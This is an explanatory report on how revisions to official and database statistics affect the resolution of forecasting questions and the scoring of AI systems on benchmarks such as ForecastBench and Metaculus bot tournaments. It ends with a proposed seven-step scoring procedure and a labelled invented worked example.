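The question's wording sets the earliest date for reading the data but not the latest. Reading the data on, say, 1 March instead of 19 January could change the result because forecasters choose between brackets, such as "at least 40, but fewer than 80". When the question opened, ACLED showed 42 deaths for the previous year, so removing three of them would have moved that year to the bracket below.

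Forecasters on CSET-Foretell, a site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had to predict how much money private US technology companies would raise in the second half of 2021, according to the business database Crunchbase. Only deals entered within 30 days of their announcement counted, so each deal had its own cutoff. Historically, 80% of new funding had been entered within that time. The question is preserved in a data file that Sempere (2021) posted as *Fixeed mistake where cset and gjopen markets were formtted wrong*.

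The cutoff makes the total too low, but by a roughly known amount. The site's chart of earlier periods used the same cutoff, so forecasters compared figures of the same age. The explanation of the rule was less careful, because it derived the cutoff from the resolution date, 30 days after the period ended. A database downloaded on that date also includes July deals entered in October, which the 30-day rule excludes, so the two readings give different totals.

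Forecasters may also have overlooked the cutoff. For the second half of 2020, the crowd's mean forecast was $73.7 billion and the answer was $59.0 billion. If $59.0 billion was 80% of the eventual total, the total was $73.75 billion, almost exactly the crowd's forecast. This could be a coincidence, because on a similar question about startups the crowd predicted $19.35 billion, which was close to the answer of $18.67 billion and far below the $23.3 billion that the same calculation gives for the eventual total. Either way, a forecaster who predicts the eventual total perfectly will overshoot the answer by 25% under this rule.

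### The source or the truth

Metaculus, a forecasting site that ranks people and AI systems by their scores, distinguishes between two kinds of question. Some are about what a particular organisation will publish or decide, such as the number of electoral votes according to the Electoral College. Others, such as US COVID-19 deaths in 2021 according to the CDC, are about the truth and use a source as an acceptable approximation. Metaculus admits that it is often unclear which kind a question is.

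The best forecast depends on whether a question is about the count published on the resolution date or the true count. Suppose a disease agency's count on that date will probably be about 95,000 deaths, and late death certificates will probably raise it to 105,000. Asked whether deaths will exceed 100,000, a forecaster predicting the published count might answer 20%, and one predicting the true count might answer 80%. Even though they expect the same counts, one will get a Brier score of 0.04 and the other 0.64.

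Metaculus sometimes resolves a question again because it finds that the first resolution was wrong given the information available at the time, so an ordinary later revision would not normally qualify. A question can also provide for a second resolution in advance. For example, it may resolve on early election results and change if the final results differ. Forecasters then get quick feedback and eventually a score against a better figure, but a leaderboard may change after a developer has already reported its result.

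If a source becomes defunct or inadequate, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question's terms exclude this. If nobody can establish what happened, the question resolves as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them, or an assumption behind it proved false, Metaculus annuls it. Questions often assume, without stating it, that a source will keep the same methodology, an assumption that would have failed for China's youth unemployment rate. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so they drop out of the sample, with the effects on measured skill described earlier.

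Even clearly worded questions often don't specify which vintage of the data to use. Metaculus gives the example of a question on average weekly jobless claims in July 2021, which it resolved at 395,000. The same source may show a different number after the yearly update of the seasonal factors.

### How often people dispute a result

Disputes are rare on Polymarket. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted 4,334 disputes and 2,122,993 settlements through UMA up to 1 September 2026, or about one dispute for every 490 settlements. The disputes involved 2,358 markets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among 140,582 in October 2025, about 0.4%. The disputed events accounted for $972 million in trading.

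Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules. Half the markets in the test set had led to disputes, and the best model was right 57% of the time. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and late official confirmation, not from unclear wording. This evidence is indirect, because the models may just be poor at spotting ambiguity.

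These counts provide little information about revisions to official statistics. People dispute an answer in the hours or days after someone proposes it, but agencies often revise their figures weeks or months later, so a market on June 2025 payrolls that settled at 147,000 would count as undisputed. A low dispute rate shows that traders agreed on how to read the source at the time. Metaculus's rules give examples of annulled and re-resolved questions but no totals, so they do not show how often a later correction changes a score.

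### Comparing the designs

| Design | Promptness | Closeness to the truth | Room for dispute | Room for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: first release | Minutes after Kalshi decides the result | As good as the first figure | Small, unless no figure appears | Small for official statistics |
| Polymarket: earthquake with 24-hour period | A day, plus UMA's own process | Includes early corrections | Moderate | Traders can time proposals or dispute on technicalities |
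| Good Judgment Open: earliest reading date | Weeks | Includes many late reports | Small, but the exact date is open | The site could choose when to read the data |
| CSET-Foretell: 30-day cutoff | 30 days | About 80% of the total | Moderate, because the cutoff has two readings | Companies could delay entering a deal |
| Metaculus: case by case | Varies | Can follow later figures | Moderate, since administrators use judgment | Forecasters can argue for the reading that suits them |

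Waiting longer usually gives a more complete figure, but disputes can still arise. The rule's exact wording matters as much as the wait, including whether it sets a last date for checking the source.

Settling a contract on the figure at a stated moment can also make cheating easier if traders can influence that figure. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. The contracts settled on a single price reading at the end. After the contracts launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds, and part of the resulting price change soon reversed. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the periods with the largest late trades and broke even in the rest.

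In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle these contracts on an average price, and it soon used the average over the last 60 seconds. With that average, a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts identified in the same way made $7.4 million in the manipulated periods. Over an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000.

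Traders cannot manipulate a payroll count this way, so there is less reason to average several readings of an official statistic. The risk of manipulation is greater for databases that depend on voluntary reports, such as Crunchbase, because someone with a stake in the answer may also supply some of the data.

### Does a first-release rule remove the problem?

Under a first-release rule, later revisions to a figure cannot change forecasters' scores. An exchange that has already paid its traders has almost no alternative to such a rule.

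The rule does not make the first figure more accurate, though, so a forecast of the first release is not a forecast of the later one. Suppose forecasters' uncertainty about a payroll release has a standard deviation of 75,000 jobs, and the market gives an 80% chance that the first figure will exceed 100,000. If revisions are unpredictable news with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 64,000, the combined standard deviation is

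√(75² + 64²) ≈ 99 (thousand jobs)

and the chance that the third estimate will exceed 100,000 is only about 74%. Someone who reads the market price as a probability about the economy will be overconfident. If the first release also contains predictable errors, the rule rewards forecasters who learn those errors, as the economists' debate over vintages showed.

Scoring market prices against revised data is a mistake, because traders were paid for predicting the first release. Jia and colleagues derived monthly inflation expectations from Polymarket prices and compared them with published inflation in 13 months. A fair comparison of this kind uses the figures that settled the contracts, not a series that BLS later adjusted with new seasonal factors.

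A market that settles on the first release can still change its source. Kalshi switched its temperature contracts from the National Weather Service to The Weather Company, so *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) includes only contracts that settled on the Weather Service's report. An AI forecaster's record that spans the switch would mix two measures, even though each contract settled on its first official reading.

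Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Two Models of Event Finality* that similar contracts on different platforms can have the same answer but differ in their sources, rounding, deadlines or treatment of corrections. While preparing the study of decidability, Nechepurenko found 1,405 possible matches between Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and had accepted none as equivalent. A tester who compares an AI forecaster with a market price therefore has to use a contract with the same resolution rule as the forecaster's question, or the comparison will partly measure the difference between the rules.

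## AI benchmarks that score against revisable data

Unlike an exchange, a benchmark has no traders to pay, so its organisers can keep updating the answers as the data change. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in past forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench releases 500 yes/no questions about the future every two weeks. Half come from four platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates the other half, the *dataset questions*, from ACLED, Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, FRED (the St. Louis Fed's database of economic series) and DBnomics, which gathers statistics from many agencies. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *ForecastBench* that they continuously resolve dataset questions to the latest available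 value. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) confirm in conference slides of the same title that this includes revisions.

Under this rule, the answer to a question on whether US payrolls grew in June 2025 would have changed from yes to no in September, changing the scores of entries that included a forecast for it.

Each dataset question asks for forecasts at up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years after the forecasts are due. A revision to one series can therefore change several results at once, and a question from 2024 can still gain new results in 2034.

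| Part of the score | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The forecasts | Fixed on the due date |
| The current value that forecasters see | Fixed when the institute builds the question set, usually ten days before the due date |
| Outcome of a platform question | The crowd's latest forecast until the platform resolves the question, then the official answer |
| Outcome of a dataset question | The newest data |
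| Estimated difficulty of a platform question | Fixed once the question resolves, on the main leaderboard |
| Estimated difficulty of a dataset question | Estimated from all entries' scores |

The two halves of the benchmark can therefore use different vintages of the same statistic. A Polymarket question on June payrolls that settled on the first release would keep its answer, while the answer to a question generated from FRED would change with the revisions. The institute weights the two halves equally, so an overall score can combine scores for forecasting the first release and the revised figure.

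### The comparison value and share prices

Many dataset questions ask whether a figure will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. A revision to either value can change the answer.

The answer to a question that compares two dates can depend on whether the software re-reads both figures or only the later one. Suppose forecasts were due in late September 2025 on whether payrolls would be higher 180 days later. In between, the benchmark revision of February 2026 lowered the job count by roughly 900,000. If the software kept the September figure as first published, employers would have had to add about 900,000 jobs in six months for the answer to be yes. If it re-reads both figures, any increase is enough. The rule of resolving to the latest data implies that it re-reads both, though this is an inference from the rule's wording.

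Taking both figures from one vintage does not help when one covers a more recent period than the other. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives an example question, based on ACLED data, that asks whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its 30-day average over the 360 days before the forecast date. Suppose the true average is 200 riots and the new period has 216. If the first reading includes 99% of the older riots but only 90% of the newer ones, the new count is 194 against an average of 198, and the answer is no. The answer changes to yes when the late reports arrive. Early readings of such questions therefore lean towards no, which favours a system that usually predicts no increase.

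The share-price question is whether a company's closing price, adjusted for splits, will be higher on the later date than on the forecast date. If a share closes at $200 on the forecast date and at $52 after a four-for-one split, the answer is yes, because $52 is equivalent to $208 before the split. If the company is delisted, the question resolves on its final closing price.

Dividends are less clear. Suppose a share closes at $100, pays a $1 dividend and later closes at $99.50. The closing price has fallen, so the answer to "Did it rise?" is no. Financial websites also publish prices adjusted for dividends, which would put the starting price at about $99 and make the answer yes. Since the question asks about the closing price, dividends presumably do not count.

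### How a flip enters the difficulty adjustment

At first the institute ranked entries by their plain Brier scores. This worked while everyone answered the same questions, but newer systems answer different ones. The institute now adjusts each score for difficulty. For dataset questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a part for the forecaster, a part for the question and a remainder:

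Bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here αᵢ measures how badly forecaster i usually does, and γⱼ measures how hard question j is. The adjusted score is Bᵢⱼ − γⱼ. A forecaster gets less credit for doing well on an easy question and a smaller penalty for doing badly on a hard one.

A flip from yes to no changes forecaster i's Brier score by 2pᵢ − 1, as shown earlier. It changes the question's estimated difficulty by about 2p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the average probability among everyone who answered. The adjusted score therefore changes by about

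(2pᵢ − 1) − (2p̄ − 1) = 2(pᵢ − p̄)

If a forecast was 80% and the average was 70%, the flip adds 0.60 to the raw score but only 0.20 to the adjusted score. The adjustment removes the part of the increase that all the forecasters share. For platform questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date, so the market price replaces the average in the formula.

If a revision flips a question's outcome, the gap between the scores of two forecasters who answered it changes by 2(p₁ − p₂), with or without the adjustment. But the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and Bastani and colleagues point out that they share no questions with GPT-4.5. The institute compares the two through models that answered questions in both periods. A flip on a 2024 question changes the superforecasters' score according to how far their forecast was from the others in that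 round, and GPT-4.5 has no matching flip.

Scores can also change when no data have changed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked five days of the institute's difficulty estimates for 2,987 platform questions. None changed on the main leaderboard, which allows tools and other aids, but all of them changed on a second leaderboard for unaided models, where the institute estimates their difficulty with fixed effects. The main leaderboard also uses fixed effects for dataset questions, so their difficulty estimates probably change too.

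The scale moves too. The institute reports a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. Before taking the root, the institute adds the average difficulty of the questions back to the adjusted score. Dominus calculates that this average rose by 36.9% for platform questions between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index on those questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Readers therefore can't tell from the leaderboard whether a revision caused an old score to change.

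### Two years of corrections against a few weeks

The superforecasters' forecasts for dates up to a year ahead have all come due, and the data used to score the shortest ones have had more than two years of revisions. By contrast, a new AI entry appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. By then only its 7-day forecasts have come due, and the data used to score them are a few days old. The entry joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when its 30-day forecasts have also come due.

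The human score therefore rests mostly on mature figures, while a new entry's score rests on something close to first releases. This is an inference from the rules, as is the likely effect on rankings. Errors that hurt every entry on a question mostly raise that question's estimated difficulty, so they drop out of the adjusted scores. Entries that lean towards the answers early data support keep their advantage, so they would rank too high at first and lose ground as the data filled in.

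Some entries have fallen in the rankings, though probably for reasons other than data revision. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. Good Judgment attributes this to noise in a small sample as more questions resolved. The institute's stability analysis suggests that its preliminary rankings are robust. Neither account separates newly resolved questions from revised ones.

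### Where AI forecasters stand

In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best language model, but the gap has since closed. Thirty-nine of them answered questions from a set of 200, and their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.122 for the model.

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | AI score minus human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (unadjusted scores) | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
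| Autumn 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Early 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |
| August 2026, platform questions only | 0.060 | 0.055 | −0.005 |

The last row comes from the adjusted scores that Dominus reports. The superforecasters' overall score worsened by 0.005 between the second and third rows, with no new forecasts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. In one-sided tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.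 Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on platform questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The institute cautioned that the comparison with 2024 relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied eight days later that the AI systems had been compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but several of its objections have merit. The human forecasts date from July 2024, while developers keep improving their systems and now know exactly which datasets the questions come from. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and Good Judgment says those in the study worked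 largely alone. That is somewhat overstated, because Karger and colleagues let participants see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine-day study. However, only about eight superforecasters on average answered each question, and Good Judgment's smallest commercial projects use at least 16.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entries on its main leaderboard the market price for each platform question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date and found that 442 did significantly worse and that, after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Parity on platform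 questions may therefore be partly due to both sides staying near that price, which the superforecasters also saw.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows the field, had dropped most such reservations by November. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

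### How far flips could move the ranking

If revisions flip the answers to a share s of the dataset questions, and two forecasters' probabilities on those questions differ by d on average, the gap between their Brier scores changes by at most 2sd. If 2% of the questions flip and the average difference is 0.1, the limit is 0.004. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Share of questions that flip | Difference of 0.05 | Difference of 0.1 | Difference of 0.2 |
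|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

These figures are for the dataset half of the benchmark. The institute does not re-read the other half in the same way, so the effect on the overall score is half as large, 0.002 in the main case.

The 2% is an assumption. Past share prices and most Wikipedia facts, such as who held a swimming record on a given date, are rarely revised. If only answers to ACLED and FRED questions flip, and each of the five sources supplies a fifth of the dataset questions, then 5% of the ACLED and FRED answers must flip to reach 2% overall. That seems possible for conflict counts, given the size of ACLED's corrections, but FRED also carries interest rates and other series that nobody revises. Anyone could measure the true rate by comparing the answers the institute published on two dates.

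Reaching the limit of 0.004 also requires every flip to hurt the same forecaster. The superforecasters' dataset score covers 521 results, so 2% is about ten flips. If each flip were independent and equally likely to help or hurt them, the typical change would be √10 × 0.2/521, or about 0.001. But the 521 results come from only about 110 questions, most of them with forecasts for five dates, and a correction to the comparison value can flip all five together. Ten flipped results from two questions would typically move the score by about 0.003.

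Revisions can't explain how AI systems caught up. A shift of 0.002 in the overall score is small next to the 0.017 that separated the superforecasters from the best AI in early 2026, and even the largest entry in the table, 0.020, would move the overall score by only 0.010. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.020 a year on dataset questions, so a shift of 0.004 there equals about ten weeks of progress. The superforecasters' original score of 0.096 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.076 to 0.116, far wider than any of these shifts.

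Revisions could, however, change which forecaster ranks first. On the 2024 leaderboard for AI systems alone, the ten best scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.143, so neighbours were about 0.002 apart on average. The leading systems and the superforecasters are now about level, so a shift of that size can decide which is first. Chance can also cause a shift that large, so such a small lead means little with or without revisions.

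The institute announced three changes for autumn 2026: a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions, and questions that ask for quantiles. In the new round, people and current AI systems answer the same questions with data of the same age, which removes the imbalance at least until the next generation of models arrives. Quantile questions make scores more exposed to revisions, because any revision changes a quantile score, while a yes/no answer changes only when a revision moves the value across the threshold.

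### The Metaculus bot tournaments

Metaculus compares AI systems with people on new questions every season, so both sides face the same outcomes at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 327 questions to 173 bots and 100 of the same questions to ten professional forecasters. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then combined the ten bots that scored best on the other questions into a team and compared it with the professional team.

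For a yes/no question that resolves to yes, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability). A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
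| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). A lead of that size is equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome about 70.2% when the bots gave it 70%. Neither 2026 season supports Good Judgment's July claim that the professionals had led every season by a large margin. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

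A single revised answer could account for a lead this small. Suppose the bots gave yes an 80% probability and the professionals gave it 75%. The bots score −22.3 points if the answer is no and +6.5 if it is yes, a difference of 28.8. The spring comparison counted 99 questions, so changing one such answer from no to yes would raise the bots' average by 0.29 points.

Metaculus rarely changes an answer because of a later revision, so this mostly shows how fragile a small lead is. A disputed reading of the source on the day of resolution would have the same effect. Cancelled questions matter less for the comparison with people than for the ranking of bots. In spring, Metaculus cancelled 29 of the 227 questions that only bots answered, but just one of the 100 that professionals also answered.

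### Exact values and automatic resolvers

FutureX, a live benchmark for AI agents, requires the exact published value. Scores on such questions depend much more on which vintage of the data is used than scores on ForecastBench's yes/no questions do. BLS has published four different figures for June 2025 job growth, so an answer that matches one is wrong on the other three, but the answer to whether jobs grew at all has changed only once.

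The sensitivity of exact-value questions to revisions can be an advantage, because the evaluator has to choose at the start which version of the data, or vintage, to score against. The natural choice is the figure on the day of publication, which the evaluator has to save because the same web page may later show a different one. With a yes/no question, the evaluator can overlook the vintage for months, until a revision crosses the threshold.

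Some evaluators instead have a language model find the answer months after the question was written, as *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* does. Its automated resolver made four mistakes in 100 checked questions, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%. If the mistakes are random, a forecaster who states the true probabilities could keep between 60% and 96% of its measured skill. This range is too wide to tell whether the resolver is closer in reliability to the people who propose answers on Polymarket or to GPT-4o.

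The error rate also does not show which vintage the resolver uses. Suppose it must decide in December 2025 whether June job growth exceeded 100,000. A search finds July news articles reporting 147,000, August articles reporting 14,000, and the current official table, which shows a loss of 13,000. All three sources are genuine, so if the question does not name a release, the answer depends on which page ranks highest in the search, and two runs of the same resolver can disagree.

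A manual check may not catch this. Suppose the question writer meant the first release, but the checker looks up the official table in December. The checker also finds a loss, agrees with a resolver that answered no, and records no error. The measured error rate then includes misreadings and invented facts but leaves out errors from using the wrong release, unless the checker uses the figure the question writer intended.

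Unlike clerical mistakes, these hidden mistakes are systematic. A resolver that uses current tables scores every question on revised data. One that relies on news coverage scores mostly on first releases, because the first announcement usually gets the most coverage. If an evaluator changes the resolver's search tool or underlying model between two rounds, the benchmark may switch from one vintage to the other, and the forecasters' scores can change even though the questions and forecasts stay the same.

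## A scoring procedure for revisable data

If an automated resolver switches between vintages unnoticed, evaluators can repair the scores only if someone recorded which figure settled each question. An evaluator can prevent this problem with a seven-step procedure. Statisticians, epidemiologists and forecasting sites already take most of these steps, but none of the organisations described so far takes all of them.

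### Before the figure comes out

Step 1 is to name the source, the series, its version, the vintage and the date on which someone will read the figure. For example, a question could read, "Will the seasonally adjusted change in total nonfarm payrolls for March 2027, as first published in BLS's *The Employment Situation*, exceed 100,000? An administrator will read the figure on the day of publication." Without these details, a question about job growth in June 2025 has four official answers.

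Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that the psychologist Philip Tetlock uses, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the question's conditions came true. A question about a BLS figure that gets revised fails this test if it doesn't specify which report counts, even if the clairvoyant foresaw every report. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, reviewers assume that a question is about the "true answer" unless its author stresses that it is about a particular source. This default doesn't settle which vintage of a revised figure to use, so the author has to specify one.

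This procedure makes questions longer and adds work. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and reading a figure on two dates takes more of that time unless a program does it.

Step 2 is to record the forecasts before the figure comes out, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Metaculus tells question writers to close a question immediately before a scheduled data release. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) describes a hub that collected forecasts for 32 countries every week for a year and archived them publicly with time stamps, partly to prevent retrospective claims of performance.

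A developer who wants to keep forecasts private can publish a *hash* instead, which is a short code computed from the forecast file. If the file changes, so does its hash. Ahmed recommends hashing and time-stamping predictions, and recording the exact version of a pretrained model, because a developer can update a model without changing its name. The main drawback of this step is that a prospective test produces no scores until the figures appear.

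### Saving the data

Step 3 is to save a copy of the source on every scoring date, because publishers often overwrite the old figure on the same page. *Target data*, a guide for organisers of epidemic forecasting hubs, recommends that any system supplying outcome data be able to return them as they stood in the past. According to *Understanding and accessing versioned data*, Delphi's epidemic data service can do this, but it returns the newest version unless the user asks for the data known as of a given date. A tester who forgets to set the date therefore gets revised data without warning.

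Storage costs almost nothing, but if the source has no archive, nobody can recover a missed copy. Ahmed warns that even when an archive exists, its earliest figure isn't always the first release, because a series can enter the archive after several revisions.

### Scoring and reporting

Step 4 is to score every forecast twice, once against the first release and once against a mature value taken at a fixed lag. The first score is available quickly, and the second is usually closer to the truth. Scoring only against the latest value is a poor substitute for either, because data for older questions have had more time to be revised, as happens on ForecastBench.

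In the Philadelphia Fed's 2010 evaluation of its Survey of Professional Forecasters, Stark scored the same forecasts against the first release, the figures published one, five and nine quarters later, and the latest figure. For current-quarter output growth from 1985 to 2007, the root-mean-square error rose from 1.40 percentage points on the first release to 1.68 one quarter later and 1.87 nine quarters later. For inflation, it stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 on all five.

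The main drawback of step 4 is that it delays the final ranking by months. For payrolls, even a 180-day lag often misses the benchmark revision, though it covers the late survey replies. An evaluator could choose a longer lag for payrolls than for consumer prices, but has to do so before seeing any results.

Both figures in a growth rate need to come from the same vintage. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares first releases with final values for several US series and reports that one revision, linked to a benchmark update in 2023, changed yearly output growth by 15.1 percentage points. A change this large probably comes from combining figures from two base years.

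Step 5 is to publish the flip rate and state whether both scores give the same ranking. This takes a few lines of code once the evaluator has scored twice. Stark found that revisions mostly did not change how the poll ranked against simple models, although its lead could shrink. When scored on the first release, its RMSE for current-quarter output growth was nearly 20% lower than the autoregressions', but the margin was considerably smaller on later figures.

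Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, made a similar check on 9.7 million forecasts. They removed every week whose case count was later revised, reran their comparison of the models, and found essentially the same results. The findings therefore did not depend on the revised weeks, but the check does not show how the models would have ranked if scored only against the counts first reported.

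Step 6 is to calculate the margin of error by grouping questions that share a release or a benchmark revision. Suppose an evaluator has 60 questions, five on each of 12 monthly releases. The difference between two forecasters' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.3, and these differences have a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same release. Treating all 60 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.039, so a lead of 0.10 is 2.6 standard errors. Allowing for the correlation raises the standard error to 0.067, so the same lead is 1.5 standard errors.

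Resampling whole groups, as Ahmed's software does, avoids assuming a correlation. If one benchmark revision covers all 12 releases, the mature scores form only one group, and no calculation can show how the lead would vary under a different benchmark. The test therefore has to run longer, perhaps for several years in the case of payrolls. Sherratt and colleagues used no formal test because they thought it unclear how best to do this for many models at once.

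### Changed or missing measures

Step 7 is to state, before forecasting begins, what will happen if the publisher redefines the measure or does not publish it. An evaluator who decides afterwards already knows which forecaster each choice would help. Under the Metaculus guidelines, question authors should plan for a source that stops publishing.

A workable rule could have three parts:

- If the figure is late, wait up to 90 days.
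- If the publisher changes the measure and the old and new versions overlap, convert the new figure to the old scale.
- If there is no overlap, cancel the question and publish the scores both with and without it, using the new measure for the provisional answer.

No rule covers every situation. Lopez and colleagues note that the definition of a COVID-19 case changed over time and differed between states, partly because of home testing, so even a fixed source did not always measure the same thing.

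### Two targets and a forecast of the revision

Ahmed's VINTAGE-TS, published in September 2026, defines the two outcomes of step 4 precisely enough for a program to use. It is a proposed version of Chronos-2, a time-series model trained in advance on many series, that also receives the revision history. For a figure first published on day r, the targets are:

- first value F = the figure on day r
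- mature value M = the figure in force on day r + 180
- revision D = M − F

The mature value, M, is the figure as it stood at 180 days, not the next revision after that or the latest download. If nobody has revised the figure by then, M equals the original figure, F. If the archive does not cover that day, M is missing, and the evaluator must not substitute a newer figure.

The system forecasts F and M together, including how closely their errors are related, which also gives a forecast of the revision. Its mean is the mean of M minus the mean of F, and its variance is

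Var(D) = Var(M) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(F, M)

In the earlier payroll example, the first release has a standard deviation of 75,000 jobs and the revision is unpredictable news with a standard deviation of 64,000, so the mature value has a standard deviation of 99,000. Because M is F plus a revision uncorrelated with F, the covariance of F and M is the variance of F, 75² = 5,625 in thousands of jobs squared. The formula gives the revision a variance of 9,721 + 5,625 − 11,250 = 4,096, which is 64². A system that forecast F and M separately and treated them as independent would get a standard deviation of 124,000 for the revision, and would put the chance of a downward revision of more than 50,000 jobs at 34% instead of 22%.

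Ahmed has run tests only on invented series whose errors shrink with age. The planned tests with Chronos-2 and with real data from ALFRED have not taken place, so there is no evidence yet that the system forecasts better than others. On the invented series, a simple linear model did worse with the revision history than without it, with an average error on the mature value over five runs of 1.23 compared with 1.01. A statistical model designed for errors that fade with age reached 0.92, but the invented data suited it.

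Scoring on both targets may also help reveal leaks of later data into a backtest. In the tests, Ahmed gave one model later revisions that would not have been available at the time. In a single run with 48 forecasts per target, its error on the mature value fell from 0.75 to 0.67, but its error on the first release rose from 0.98 to 1.17. Only the increase was larger than chance would easily explain. A backtest that scores well on mature values but poorly on first releases may therefore have a leak.

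### An invented example

The eight questions below, their figures and both forecasters are invented. The mature value is the figure after 180 days, and the latest value is the one on the publisher's website two years later.

| Question | First release | Mature value | Latest value | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payroll growth above 100,000? | 120,000 (yes) | 70,000 (no) | 65,000 (no) | 70% | 40% |
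| 2. Twelve-month inflation at least 3.0%? | 3.1% (yes) | 3.1% (yes) | 3.1% (yes) | 80% | 70% |
| 3. Unemployment rate above 4.5%? | 4.3% (no) | 4.3% (no) | 4.4% (no) | 20% | 20% |
| 4. Weekly jobless claims below 230,000? | 221,000 (yes) | 221,000 (yes) | 224,000 (yes) | 90% | 80% |
| 5. Weekly flu admissions above 20,000? | 17,200 (no) | 18,900 (no) | 18,900 (no) | 40% | 30% |
| 6. Monthly conflict events above 500? | 540 (yes) | 610 (yes) | 615 (yes) | 80% | 60% |
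| 7. Ten-year government bond yield above 4.0%? | 3.8% (no) | 3.8% (no) | 3.8% (no) | 30% | 20% |
| 8. Output above $24.0 trillion? | 23.7 (no) | 23.8 (no) | 25.9 (yes) | 30% | 10% |

Most of the figures change, but only two answers do. The answer to question 1 flips within 180 days because of an ordinary revision. The answer to question 8 changes later, when the statistical agency moves to a new base year, which raises all output figures by about 9%. The average Brier scores are:

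| Scored on | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.070 | 0.104 | Forecaster 1 |
| Mature value | 0.120 | 0.079 | Forecaster 2 |
| Latest value | 0.170 | 0.179 | Forecaster 1 |
| Latest value, output converted to the old base year | 0.120 | 0.079 | Forecaster 2 |

The payroll flip alone reverses the ranking because it moves the gap by 2 × (0.70 − 0.40)/8 = 0.075, more than forecaster 1's lead of 0.034. Forecaster 1 is ahead again on the latest values, but only because of the new base year, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Converting output back to the old base year, as step 7 requires, removes this effect. If the agency had changed the base year within 180 days, the mature scores would have needed the same conversion.

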